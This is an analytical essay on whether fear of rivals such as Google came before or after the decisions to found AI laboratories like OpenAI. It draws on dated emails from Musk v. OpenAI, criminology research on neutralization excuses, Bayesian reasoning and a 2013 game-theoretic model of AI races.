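# What founders' emails and filings show about the origins of AI race reasoning

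## The question of order, and how dated documents bear on it

The race argument is the claim that one should build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) because someone worse or less careful will otherwise build it first. Founders of several leading AI laboratories have given it as a reason for starting them. These laboratories include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021. The laboratories usually aim to build some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, and many of the same founders have said it could do catastrophic harm. Here, "the rival" means the developer or country whose expected success is the reason to build. For OpenAI's founders, the rival was at first Google, which had bought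 the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

A person who gives a good reason for doing something dangerous may have had the reason first or found it later. For years, outsiders trying to determine the order had little evidence except interviews and the laboratories' own public statements. More evidence emerged through *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company and its leaders of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. A federal court in Oakland dismissed his claims in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late, as Ortutay reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI*. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, a stage called discovery, and the lawyers then submit the most useful ones to the court as exhibits. This process made public the emails, diary entries and text messages that The Philadelphia Inquirer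 (2026) described from the trial.

Most of these papers are dated, so a reader can compare them with each decision to build, meaning the date when founders committed people or money to a laboratory or to a large expansion of one. The reader can then ask whether fear of the rival came before the decision, helped win support for it, or appeared only afterward.

### The race argument as premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

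1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The likely builder is worse, or less careful, than we are.
3. If we build it too, the outcome will be better than if we stay out.
4. So we should build it.

Altman used a short version of the race argument in May 2015, in the email proposing a laboratory to Musk. A later version, in Time, is that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may decide the future.

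The thought "if I don't do it, someone else will" is much older than AI. Glover (1975), a moral philosopher, noted that most people are disinclined to take it very seriously once they look at particular cases, but that anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to fault. Someone who reasons this way claims only that the harm will happen anyway, so staying out makes no difference. A founder who gives the race argument goes further and claims that joining in makes things better, which requires the founder to be right about the rival's character and about the effect of one more competitor.

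The claims that a rival is less careful and that entering the field will help are both open to doubt. Any laboratory can call any other the less careful one, and two laboratories that say this of each other cannot both be right. The effect of entry is harder to judge. Defenders of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and disputes it. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that the prize may be smaller than racers suppose, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If the last point holds, a founder who enters the field to beat a rival may help to start the contest he or she feared. An essay on the AI Impacts blog objects to the word "race" itself. It argues that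 many people building AI very fast are not yet in a race in the strict sense, because that requires going fast to be each player's best selfish move. Where the incentives are different, it says, the need to win is a poor excuse for doing serious harm to other people or giving up on coordination.

The argument's soundness is separate from its role in anyone's decision. A founder can commit money because of a bad argument, or think of a good one only a year after the decision.

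### Excuses before the act and after it

Criminologists have debated a similar problem for almost seventy years. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) tried to explain why people break rules they believe in. They argued that many delinquents feel guilt, often admire honest people, and distinguish sharply between people they may victimize and people they may not. This challenged an influential view at the time, that delinquent teenagers belonged to a subculture that inverted the values of respectable society. In their account, such teenagers accept the rule but think it has exceptions, much as criminal law allows a plea of self-defense or necessity, and they stretch those exceptions to cover themselves. A neutralization is a justification of this kind, which lets people do what they would otherwise think wrong.

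Sykes and Matza described five types of neutralization. The delinquent may deny responsibility ("I didn't mean it"), deny that anyone came to harm, deny that the victim deserved better, condemn the accusers, or appeal to a higher loyalty ("I didn't do it for myself"). *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) sorts 1,251 examples from the academic and professional literature into 60 types. One example, with references going back to 1981, is very nearly the race argument: if one does not do it, someone else will, and in a worse way. The paper groups it with the excuses of people who admit breaking a norm and point out that others are as bad or worse.

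The comparison with Sykes and Matza's idea of neutralization helps because many of the founders had themselves described the technology as dangerous, and so had something to justify. Founding a company is not a crime, and calling an argument a neutralization does not refute it. Sykes and Matza were interested in what an excuse does for the person who holds it, and set aside whether it was valid.

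The dispute over order starts from one passage in the 1957 article. Sykes and Matza granted that people usually think of such justifications as coming after the act and shielding the offender from blame, but they thought that justifications also "precede deviant behavior and make deviant behavior possible." A single interview with an offender can't show whether the excuse came before or after the act, because he will probably give the same excuse either way. Researchers have to question the same people at least twice.

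Agnew (1994), in *Techniques of Neutralization and Violence*, tested whether accepting excuses for violence contributes to it. He used data from the National Youth Survey, which followed a national sample of Americans aged 11 to 17 from 1977. The data came from two rounds of interviews a year apart, with 1,655 and 1,626 respondents. Four measures recorded whether a teenager accepted excuses for violence, mainly that the victim deserved it. Only a small percentage approved of violence in general or were indifferent to it, but a large percentage accepted it in particular situations. Agnew concluded from comparisons within one round and across the two that accepting the excuses does contribute to violence. The effect was most likely among teenagers who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends.

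A person who has no objection to violence needs no excuse for it. By the same logic, a founder who sincerely fears AI has more use for a neutralization, an excuse for building it, than one who does not. Proof that a founder sincerely feared the technology therefore doesn't settle whether fear of a rival was a motive for building it or an excuse.

An earlier study, Minor's *Techniques of Neutralization* (1981), surveyed 478 students twice about minor misconduct, such as marijuana use, fighting and drunken disorder, and about the excuses they accepted for it. The results generally supported the theory. But if excuses make a first offense possible, they should matter most for people who have not yet offended, and Minor found that accepting an excuse was more strongly related to later behavior among students who had already committed the same offense.

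Maruna and Copes (2005) concluded in *What Have We Learned From Five Decades of Neutralization Research* that neutralization theory had received only mixed support. They blamed this partly on researchers who had read it as a theory of why crime begins, and asked how anyone could neutralize something before doing it. They thought neutralization helps explain why people continue with crime or give it up. They also rejected the idea that all excuses and justifications are bad.

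Later research has not settled whether excuses lead to bad behavior or follow from it. *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency* (Topalli, Higgins and Copes, 2014) followed juveniles from age 12 to 16 and found that neutralizations, or excuses for wrongdoing, had a causal effect on delinquency. *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) found among 626 young people in New Hampshire that behavior changed attitudes much more than attitudes changed behavior. *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression* (Ribeaud and Eisner, 2015) tested 1,032 children at about 11 and again at nearly 14. Once earlier aggression was taken into account, the excuses a child accepted at 11 had almost no bearing on aggression at 13, and aggression had almost no bearing on later excuses, though the two were closely associated at any one time.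 One plausible reading is that the interval was too long, since questionnaires years apart will not show which came first if the excuse and the act are only days apart.

Emails can show the order of events, since many carry a time of day as well as a date. But the emails in the court record come overwhelmingly from people who did build AI, so they cannot show how often someone with the same fear of Google stayed out. Agnew's surveys don't have this problem, because the sample could include teenagers who accepted every excuse and never hit anyone.

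### Three explanations for a founder's words

Suppose a founder writes to a colleague that they must build AGI before a certain company does. The founder could have come to write this in three ways.

Fear of the rival may have changed what this founder decided. If so, without the rival the founder would have done something else, or done the same thing later and on a smaller scale.

The founder may instead have already wanted to build, for the science, the money, the fame or the good the technology might do, and used fear of the rival to win support. This need not involve lying, since a founder who believes everything they say about the rival might have built anyway. The person to win over may even be the founder. Sykes and Matza's idea of permission applies here, because an excuse can come before an act and remove a scruple without being the reason for the act.

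The remaining possibility is an after-the-fact justification, a reason that the founder first gave after the decision it is said to explain.

If a founder's letter giving a reason is older than the commitment of people and money, the founder did not invent that reason afterward. This is the only explanation a date alone can rule out. It cannot distinguish a founder moved by fear from one looking for support, because both would have written before the decision, the second to ask for money. The lack of an early letter does not prove that the reason came late, because people also talk on the telephone and over dinner, and lawyers choose which papers a court sees.

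Minor's result suggests a further complication. Laboratories renew the decision to build with each large round of funding and each new partner, so a reason that someone thought of after the first decision is available for the second. A letter from 2017 can be too late to explain a founding in 2015 but early enough to explain an expansion in 2018, so each decision needs its own comparison of dates.

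### How far a document should shift a belief

Since dates cannot separate a founder whom fear moved from one who used the fear to persuade, other features of the documents have to do it, and they do it by degrees. The standard rule for changing a belief by degrees is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seems than another before reading the document. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the document is if the first explanation is true than if the second is. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after reading the document.

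A man buys a large dog and says he did it because of burglars. You know he has always liked dogs, so you put the odds that burglars were the real reason at 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Then his sister shows you a message from the month before in which he worried about break-ins and did not mention a dog. You guess there was a 60 percent chance he would write such a message if burglars were the reason, and a 20 percent chance if he simply wanted a dog. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, which raises the odds to even (3 to 3).

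Now his wife tells you that he had talked to her about burglars too, when she was against having a dog. He would very probably have done that whether he feared burglars or just wanted a dog. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and your odds should hardly change, however often he brought the subject up. Some months later the police catch the only burglar in the district, and the man buys a second dog. If you think this is four times as probable for a dog lover as for a frightened householder, the odds that he bought the first dog out of fear fall from even to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent.

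Nobody can measure these probabilities for letters, so any figures would be guesses. The rule is still useful because applying it means asking how probable the letter would be if the favored explanation were false. A letter about a dangerous rival, however vivid, is weak evidence of fear if a founder seeking money would have written the same letter. Ten emails from one founder to one investor in one month are not independent evidence, and a reader who multiplies their ratios as if they were will end up far too confident.

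### Four tests

The date comes first because it is the easiest to check. The evidence for it should be a letter, message or note written at the time of the events it describes. Testimony, interviews and memoirs come later, and a founder who says under oath in 2026 that he was afraid of Google in 2015 might well say so whichever of the three explanations is true. Even a reliable date for when a founder committed money shows only the latest point at which he or she can have decided, and the founder may have decided privately long before.

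The audience is often more informative. Founders write to investors, recruits, officials, the public and one another, and much of what they write is meant to get something. If a letter's reader has money to give and is known to fear a certain rival, a founder seeking support has a strong reason to mention that rival, and the likelihood ratio falls toward 1. Statements count for more when the writer had nothing to gain from them, as in a private diary or a message to someone who would rather not hear them. Even a diary can mislead, because people also make excuses to themselves, as Sykes and Matza argued.

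Another kind of evidence is what the writer gave up to act on the belief. Spending money on the laboratory is weak evidence, since somebody who just wanted to build AI would have spent it too. The sacrifices that help distinguish between the explanations make sense only if beating the rival, or keeping the technology safe from it, matters more than being the one who builds. A founder might hand control to a person with a better chance of winning, turn down money that came with dangerous conditions, or let a more careful competitor use the laboratory's staff and computers. A promise to do such a thing later deserves less weight, because promising is easier than doing it.

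The last test is whether the plan changed when facts about the rival changed. News that a rival is ahead will make almost any founder hurry, whether from fear, from ambition or because the news helps to raise money, so haste after such news is weak evidence of motive. A founder's response to news that a rival has fallen behind, or is more careful than expected, is much more useful. A founder who was driven by fear should then slow down, or at least reconsider. One who continues at the same speed and names a new rival looks more like someone who wanted to build all along. However, the new rival may be real, and a laboratory with employees and investors is hard to stop even if its founder wants to.

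## Before 2015: fear of Google and DeepMind, and the first model of an AI race

DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders later feared, began in London in 2010. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a games programmer, founded it with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, a computer scientist whose doctoral thesis was about superintelligent machines. In a written interview in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity within a year or so of human-level AI, he guessed "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

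The early sources on DeepMind mention no careless rival that Legg could have used to justify his work. The fullest account of Hassabis's motives is Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to *Book Review*, an essay about the biography on the newsletter Millicosm, Hassabis finished his PhD wanting to build AGI because he thought it would solve science and medicine, end poverty and perhaps end war. It would also have been hard to name a competitor in 2010. Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind that year partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea, according to another review of the biography, *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong. By late 2012 Thiel thought the field had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he stopped investing.

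Legg did hold the first premise of the race argument, that someone will build powerful AI whatever we do. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, which Wood (2009) wrote up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In his last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second), and that researchers would understand both deep neural networks and how brains learn from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would show promising results and get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, but there would still be no practical theory of how to make the AGI safe. Legg worried that none of these groups would know how to build it safely, and he did not say that any of them was worse than the others.

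A blog post Legg wrote the same year, criticizing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), comes closer to giving a reason for building AI. SIAI was a small nonprofit that worried about AI risk and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As Legg understood it, SIAI thought only a single, centrally coordinated project could produce something safe. Legg thought relying on one project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organization that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, drop those that stalled, and concentrate on safety once one of them began to make serious progress. This is an argument for being close to whichever team wins, and it doesn't depend on any rival being malicious. Legg was also wary of races. In the 2011 interview he said that too few people were aware of the risk, but that greater awareness might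 bring "some kind of arms race" if large companies or governments began to panic in secret.

Hassabis wanted to avoid competition. Mallaby, quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, says Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton", one project with no competitors, gave the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists at a secluded research center, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Mallaby's account is retrospective, and the leader in any field tends to think that nobody else should enter it. Still, Hassabis's plan probably didn't start as a response to a rival, since it depended on having none.

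Other people who worried about AI were already talking about Google. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) is a paraphrased transcript that both men edited. In it, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, discusses SIAI with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Dario Amodei, who helped found Anthropic ten years later. Amodei suggested that "Google or Facebook or someone in that area" might change everyone's ideas about intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted it, except for Google, "which actually is working on AGI". He did not present Google as reckless, and had earlier quoted its lead AGI developer telling other developers to listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right.

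Tallinn put the chance of death from an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. In an email a few days later, Tallinn wrote that safety research could help by making somebody more likely to build a friendly AI first. By 2011, the idea that the right people should build AGI first was circulating among people who would matter later, but it was not yet about beating a particular company.

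### Musk and the sale of DeepMind

Elon Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In a television interview in June 2014, he said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might be dangerous, rather than to make money. The interview took place five months after Google's purchase, so it is an early recollection of his motive.

DeepMind sold itself because it needed money. Hassabis disliked raising funds and was not enthusiastic about joining Google, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, but Google credibly promised him enough computing power. Facebook made a higher offer, which Hassabis turned down after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also bid, unsuccessfully. He had boasted of his investment in DeepMind to his close friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive,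 which may have helped bring about the sale.

Musk's earliest action concerning Google and AI was his attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind. In Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as related by Fortune (2023), Musk and Page argued at a birthday celebration in 2013 over whether AI could replace humans, and shortly afterward Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Musk may have bid for DeepMind because he feared what Google would do with it, or because he wanted it for himself. Mallaby leans toward the second reading, writing that a year later Musk was still bitter about losing and did not want anyone else to build AI if he could not. The bid fits both readings about equally well, but it shows that Musk cared who owned DeepMind well over a year before anyone proposed OpenAI.

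His public warnings came later in 2014. In August he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with AI "we are summoning the demon". *Superintelligence FAQ* also quotes him as calling AI "our greatest existential threat". He gave $10 million of his own money for research on the danger, which is evidence that his fear was sincere, because the money paid for other people's safety research and not for a laboratory of his own. These warnings were about AI in general, but in November, in a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge, he named DeepMind as the kind of group whose progress outsiders could not imagine.

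The best source from the time on Musk's fear of Page himself is Ashlee Vance's book, published in May 2015. An excerpt, *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, describes the dinner in Silicon Valley that opens the book. Musk told Vance he was kept up at night by the thought that Page might be building a fleet of AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind. "I'm really worried about this," he said, in a passage quoted that month in BetaNews' *Elon Musk is afraid Larry Page might end up destroying the world* (2015). He thought Page meant well but feared he would produce something evil by accident.

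Musk must have said this before the book went to press, and therefore before Altman's May 2015 email proposing a laboratory. He was speaking to a biographer, with no AI company of his own to promote and no investors to persuade. He had lost DeepMind to Page, or was about to, which may have made him more critical of Page. Even so, the remark is hard to explain as a later invention or a pitch, so it is much stronger evidence of fear than anything he said after 2015.

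### The "specieist" quarrel

Musk usually starts the story at a different point, when Page insulted him. The best-known account is a New York Times report, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). In July 2015, Musk was celebrating his 44th birthday with a three-day party in Napa Valley. Late one night, while other guests gathered to listen, Page described a future in which humans merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence compete, and the best win. Musk said the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Musk later said this was "the last straw".

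The story reached the public in 2017, two years after OpenAI's founding, in *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. According to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the book describes Page as passionately believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. (Slashdot's summary dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.) Musk told the story to a far larger audience in April 2023, in an interview with Tucker Carlson on Fox News. spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) reported the interview that week, including Musk's claim that Google wanted to build a kind of "digital god". Musk launched xAI, his own competitor to Google and OpenAI, the same year. Because the story was in print by 2017, he cannot have made it up for the lawsuit he filed in 2024.

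The date of the conversation is a bigger problem. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, and he placed the conversation in 2015, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. If it took place at the July party, it came about two months after Altman had written to Musk about a laboratory, so it may have made Musk more committed to the plan but cannot have been the plan's origin. Isaacson's date of 2013 would remove this difficulty, because it puts a quarrel before the sale of DeepMind. Both dates may be right, since the two friends probably argued about the fate of humanity more than once, and a "last straw" implies earlier ones. If there was a break in 2013, it was not complete, because Page said publicly in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, according to Fortune.

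The two accounts also portray Page differently. In Vance's book he means well but might cause harm by accident. In the party story he doesn't much mind if machines replace people, which is a worse fault and a stronger reason to start a laboratory. Only the milder version has good evidence from before the founding.

### What a model of 2013 said about joining a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of how a race to build AI might affect safety. It came out in October 2013, around the time Musk was trying to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind.

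In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, while a small µ means a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

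Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity and is the same for all teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. Against this, if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster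 more likely, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Now let µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, so that a rival's success is half as good as one's own. With two teams, the formula gives *s* = 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 1, so both teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. If a third team joins, *s* = 1 / (0.5 × 3), or two thirds, and the chance of disaster is one in three. The risk rises, even though the newcomer is no more reckless than the others, because each team now has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking a risk that matters only if it wins.

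The paper repeats the exercise for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for the same µ and *e*:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and so will a leader who can see a competitor close behind. An extra team adds to the danger in every row, but Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. An extra team can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. With µ = 4, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7 percent to 3.1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely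 to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging groups to merge, and thought that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

A founder who makes the race argument can reply that the model treats all teams as alike, whereas his own would be more careful. The reply has some force, since the model does not allow for a team that is cautious by temperament. But enmity matters as much as the number of teams. When *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster with the same two teams rises from zero to one half. In this model, a founder who did not mind which team succeeded would never cut corners, but he would also have less reason to enter. The more he dreads the rival's success, the more reason he has to build and the more safety he will give up to win. A founder who fears only that the rival will have an accident, as Musk told Vance he did,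 is in a somewhat better position, because a rival's *safe* success would not trouble him.

Future founders could have known about this model, because Bostrom described it again in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Musk and Altman both publicly recommended the book before they began planning a laboratory. Their recommendations do not prove that either of them took in the pages on racing.

### Altman's two posts

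In February 2015, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. That month he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He thought a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and that it could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without any ill will toward bacteria. Progress, he wrote, might look slow and then "go vertical." He thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably still far off, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger for that reason.

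Altman did not name a rival in either post. In the second, from March, he wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", but did not say who they were. He expected the first such machine to come from very smart people with a lot of resources, probably with US companies involved in some way. That description fits Google well enough, but he did not present it as a reason for alarm.

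His remedy was government regulation by a new US agency, with similar rules in every other country. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, the law could require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, to have a human approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of the code. Developers would have to build the first superhuman machine so that it could not harm humanity and would detect other such machines without acting against them, though he admitted that nobody knew how to do this. He also asked for a long-term plan for living with such machines and plenty of research money for groups that complied, especially those working on safety, but he did not suggest starting such a group himself.

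He also rejected one form of the race argument. Some people, he wrote, worried that regulation would slow the United States down and ensure that somebody else got there first, but he thought a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" and density of talent that US companies had. He saw the American lead, which in practice was largely Google's, as a reason the country could be careful.

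In *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that Altman's language came to mirror Musk's. If it did, Altman's warnings are much weaker evidence of what he believed, because Musk was rich, frightened of AI, and soon to be the man Altman asked for help. Altman's wording does resemble Musk's. At an MIT event in October 2014, Musk described AI as the "greatest existential threat" and called for some regulatory oversight. Four months later, Altman called it the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

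But Altman and Musk had a source in common, Bostrom's book. In his first post, Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic, and anyone who had just read it might have written that sentence without thinking of Musk. He also thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky and "especially" Amodei, who had both been arguing about these questions since at least 2011. The posts also fit poorly with an appeal to Musk. Musk was afraid of Page's Google, and a writer who wanted to please him is unlikely to have described the lead of US companies as a comfort. However, as head of Y Combinator, Altman had good reasons not to attack Google in public, and could be franker in a private letter.

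The posts therefore support Hao's argument only weakly, but the letters that followed support it better. Within three months of dismissing the worry that someone else would develop AI first, Altman wrote to Musk that someone else would, and that it should not be Google.

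## 2015: the letters that led to OpenAI

Altman emailed Musk on the evening of May 25, 2015, under the subject line "question". He had been thinking a lot about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and had concluded "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He asked what Musk thought of having Y Combinator (YC) start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and believed he could recruit many of the 50 or so best people in the field. Under his proposal, the technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the staff would receive startup-like compensation if the project worked. The project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation."

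That is nearly the whole email, as Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court file. There is little doubt about the wording of the founders' letters. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection on LessWrong, reports that its compiler checked every message and found one error, a typo that the transcription software had silently corrected. What Altman and Musk said to each other by phone is less certain.

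### Two assertions and a question

The race argument needs three premises. Altman spent half the email on one of them, that someone will build powerful AI whatever anyone does, but he gave no argument for it. He also considered only two options, stopping AI or letting it happen. In March he had wanted regulation to slow down "the bad guys", and slowing some developers for a while is a much more modest aim than stopping all of them for good.

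Altman spent only one clause on the claim that Google, the likely builder, would be worse than someone else. "Someone other than Google" could be Facebook, the Pentagon or a stranger, and he gave no reason to think any of them would be better. He did not call Google careless. Perhaps he felt that Musk, who already feared Page, needed no reason. In using the word "first", Altman also assumed, without arguing for it, that whoever gets there first will decide how things turn out for everyone else.

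He asked Musk whether joining in would make the outcome better, but never claimed that it would. The details he added (nonprofit ownership, excellent staff, respect for the law) are reasons to think that the new laboratory would be a better winner than Google. They have no bearing on how likely it was to win, or on what Google would do when a competitor tried to hire the best people in the field. Losing those people might have slowed Google down, but competition might also have made it hurry, pay more and share less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had warned in 2013 that an extra team usually makes a race more dangerous, but Google's pace does not come up in his email or in any of the main letters that followed.

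OpenAI later supplied a version of the missing premise. It wrote on its mission page that by being at the forefront, it could "influence the conditions under which AGI is created." The charity Open Philanthropy kept a copy of the page. That is a reason for entering the field, but it still doesn't address how rivals would respond. Of the three premises, this one looks most like an after-the-fact justification.

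### The Manhattan Project comparison

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, can stand for gathering the best scientists in one place with plenty of money and a single aim. Hassabis had pictured DeepMind's future that way, with no competitor in mind. Altman probably meant at least that, since his next sentence was about hiring the top 50 people.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, think he also used the comparison to describe a race against an enemy. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says such analogies were constant in the early case for OpenAI, with Google as the Nazis whenever the subject was corporate competition.

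Fear of a German bomb came before the decision to build an American one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The full-scale American program began only in 1942. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed and finished the work.

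### June: a mission, a board and a postponed letter

On June 24 Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, listed as exhibit 5 in journalist Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The mission was now "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Altman wrote that this "distributed version of the future" seemed the safest, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that required when it was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive a competitive salary and shares in YC, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built.

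Altman's June plan does not mention Google. In May he had said it would be good for anyone but Google to be first, but now the mission was for the new laboratory to be first, and he offered no new argument for this bigger ambition. The omission may have an innocent explanation, which is that Musk already agreed about Google and the two men had moved on to practical matters.

Altman's last point concerned an open letter calling for regulation of AI. In the email, published by Internal Tech Emails as *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he advised waiting for the laboratory "to get going". He could then release the letter with a message saying something like "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking a lot about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter and suspected that more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied that night,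 "Agree on all."

The delay need not have been cynical, since a call for rules may carry more weight when it comes from people the rules would bind. But anyone who thought the rules urgent had a reason to ask for them at once, and waiting ensured that the laboratory would exist before the rules did. The proposed message also put events in the wrong order. It would have given the public the impression that building AI had led Altman to think about limits, but he had published a long list of constraints in March, before he suggested any laboratory to Musk. This may be only a loose phrase in a quick email. Still, the email shows a founder planning how he would later explain his own reasoning.

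Several of OpenAI's future founders met in August. Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, later wrote on his blog that OpenAI was then "just an idea articulated over a dinner" with Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a few others. He said he joined because he had looked for a problem that mattered more to him than his own role in solving it.

### October and November: money, control and a name

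In October Altman suggested, according to Field, starting with a $100 million commitment by Musk, and asked whether Musk could give another $30 million over five years (exhibit 7). The $100 million may have been a target for all the donors together, since a draft announcement from November uses that figure for the total. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", and doubted that Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. That he considered Zuckerberg suggests that if he feared any company, it was Google in particular, and that he had no objection to taking money from another technology giant.

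He also proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk and perhaps adding three more members within a year. It would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, just as launching a missile requires a second officer's key. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction". His reply is consistent with a fear of creating another Google, but also with any large donor's wish to have a say.

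By November 20 the plan was for the ordinary board to do the safety board's job. In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that he, Musk and Sutskever should be the directors of a Delaware nonprofit. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC, and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be a better structure. Within days, after a call with Brockman, he had changed his mind and favored a pure charity (exhibit 12). So less than a month before the launch, the founders had not settled the structure that was supposed to make their laboratory a safer owner of AI than Google.

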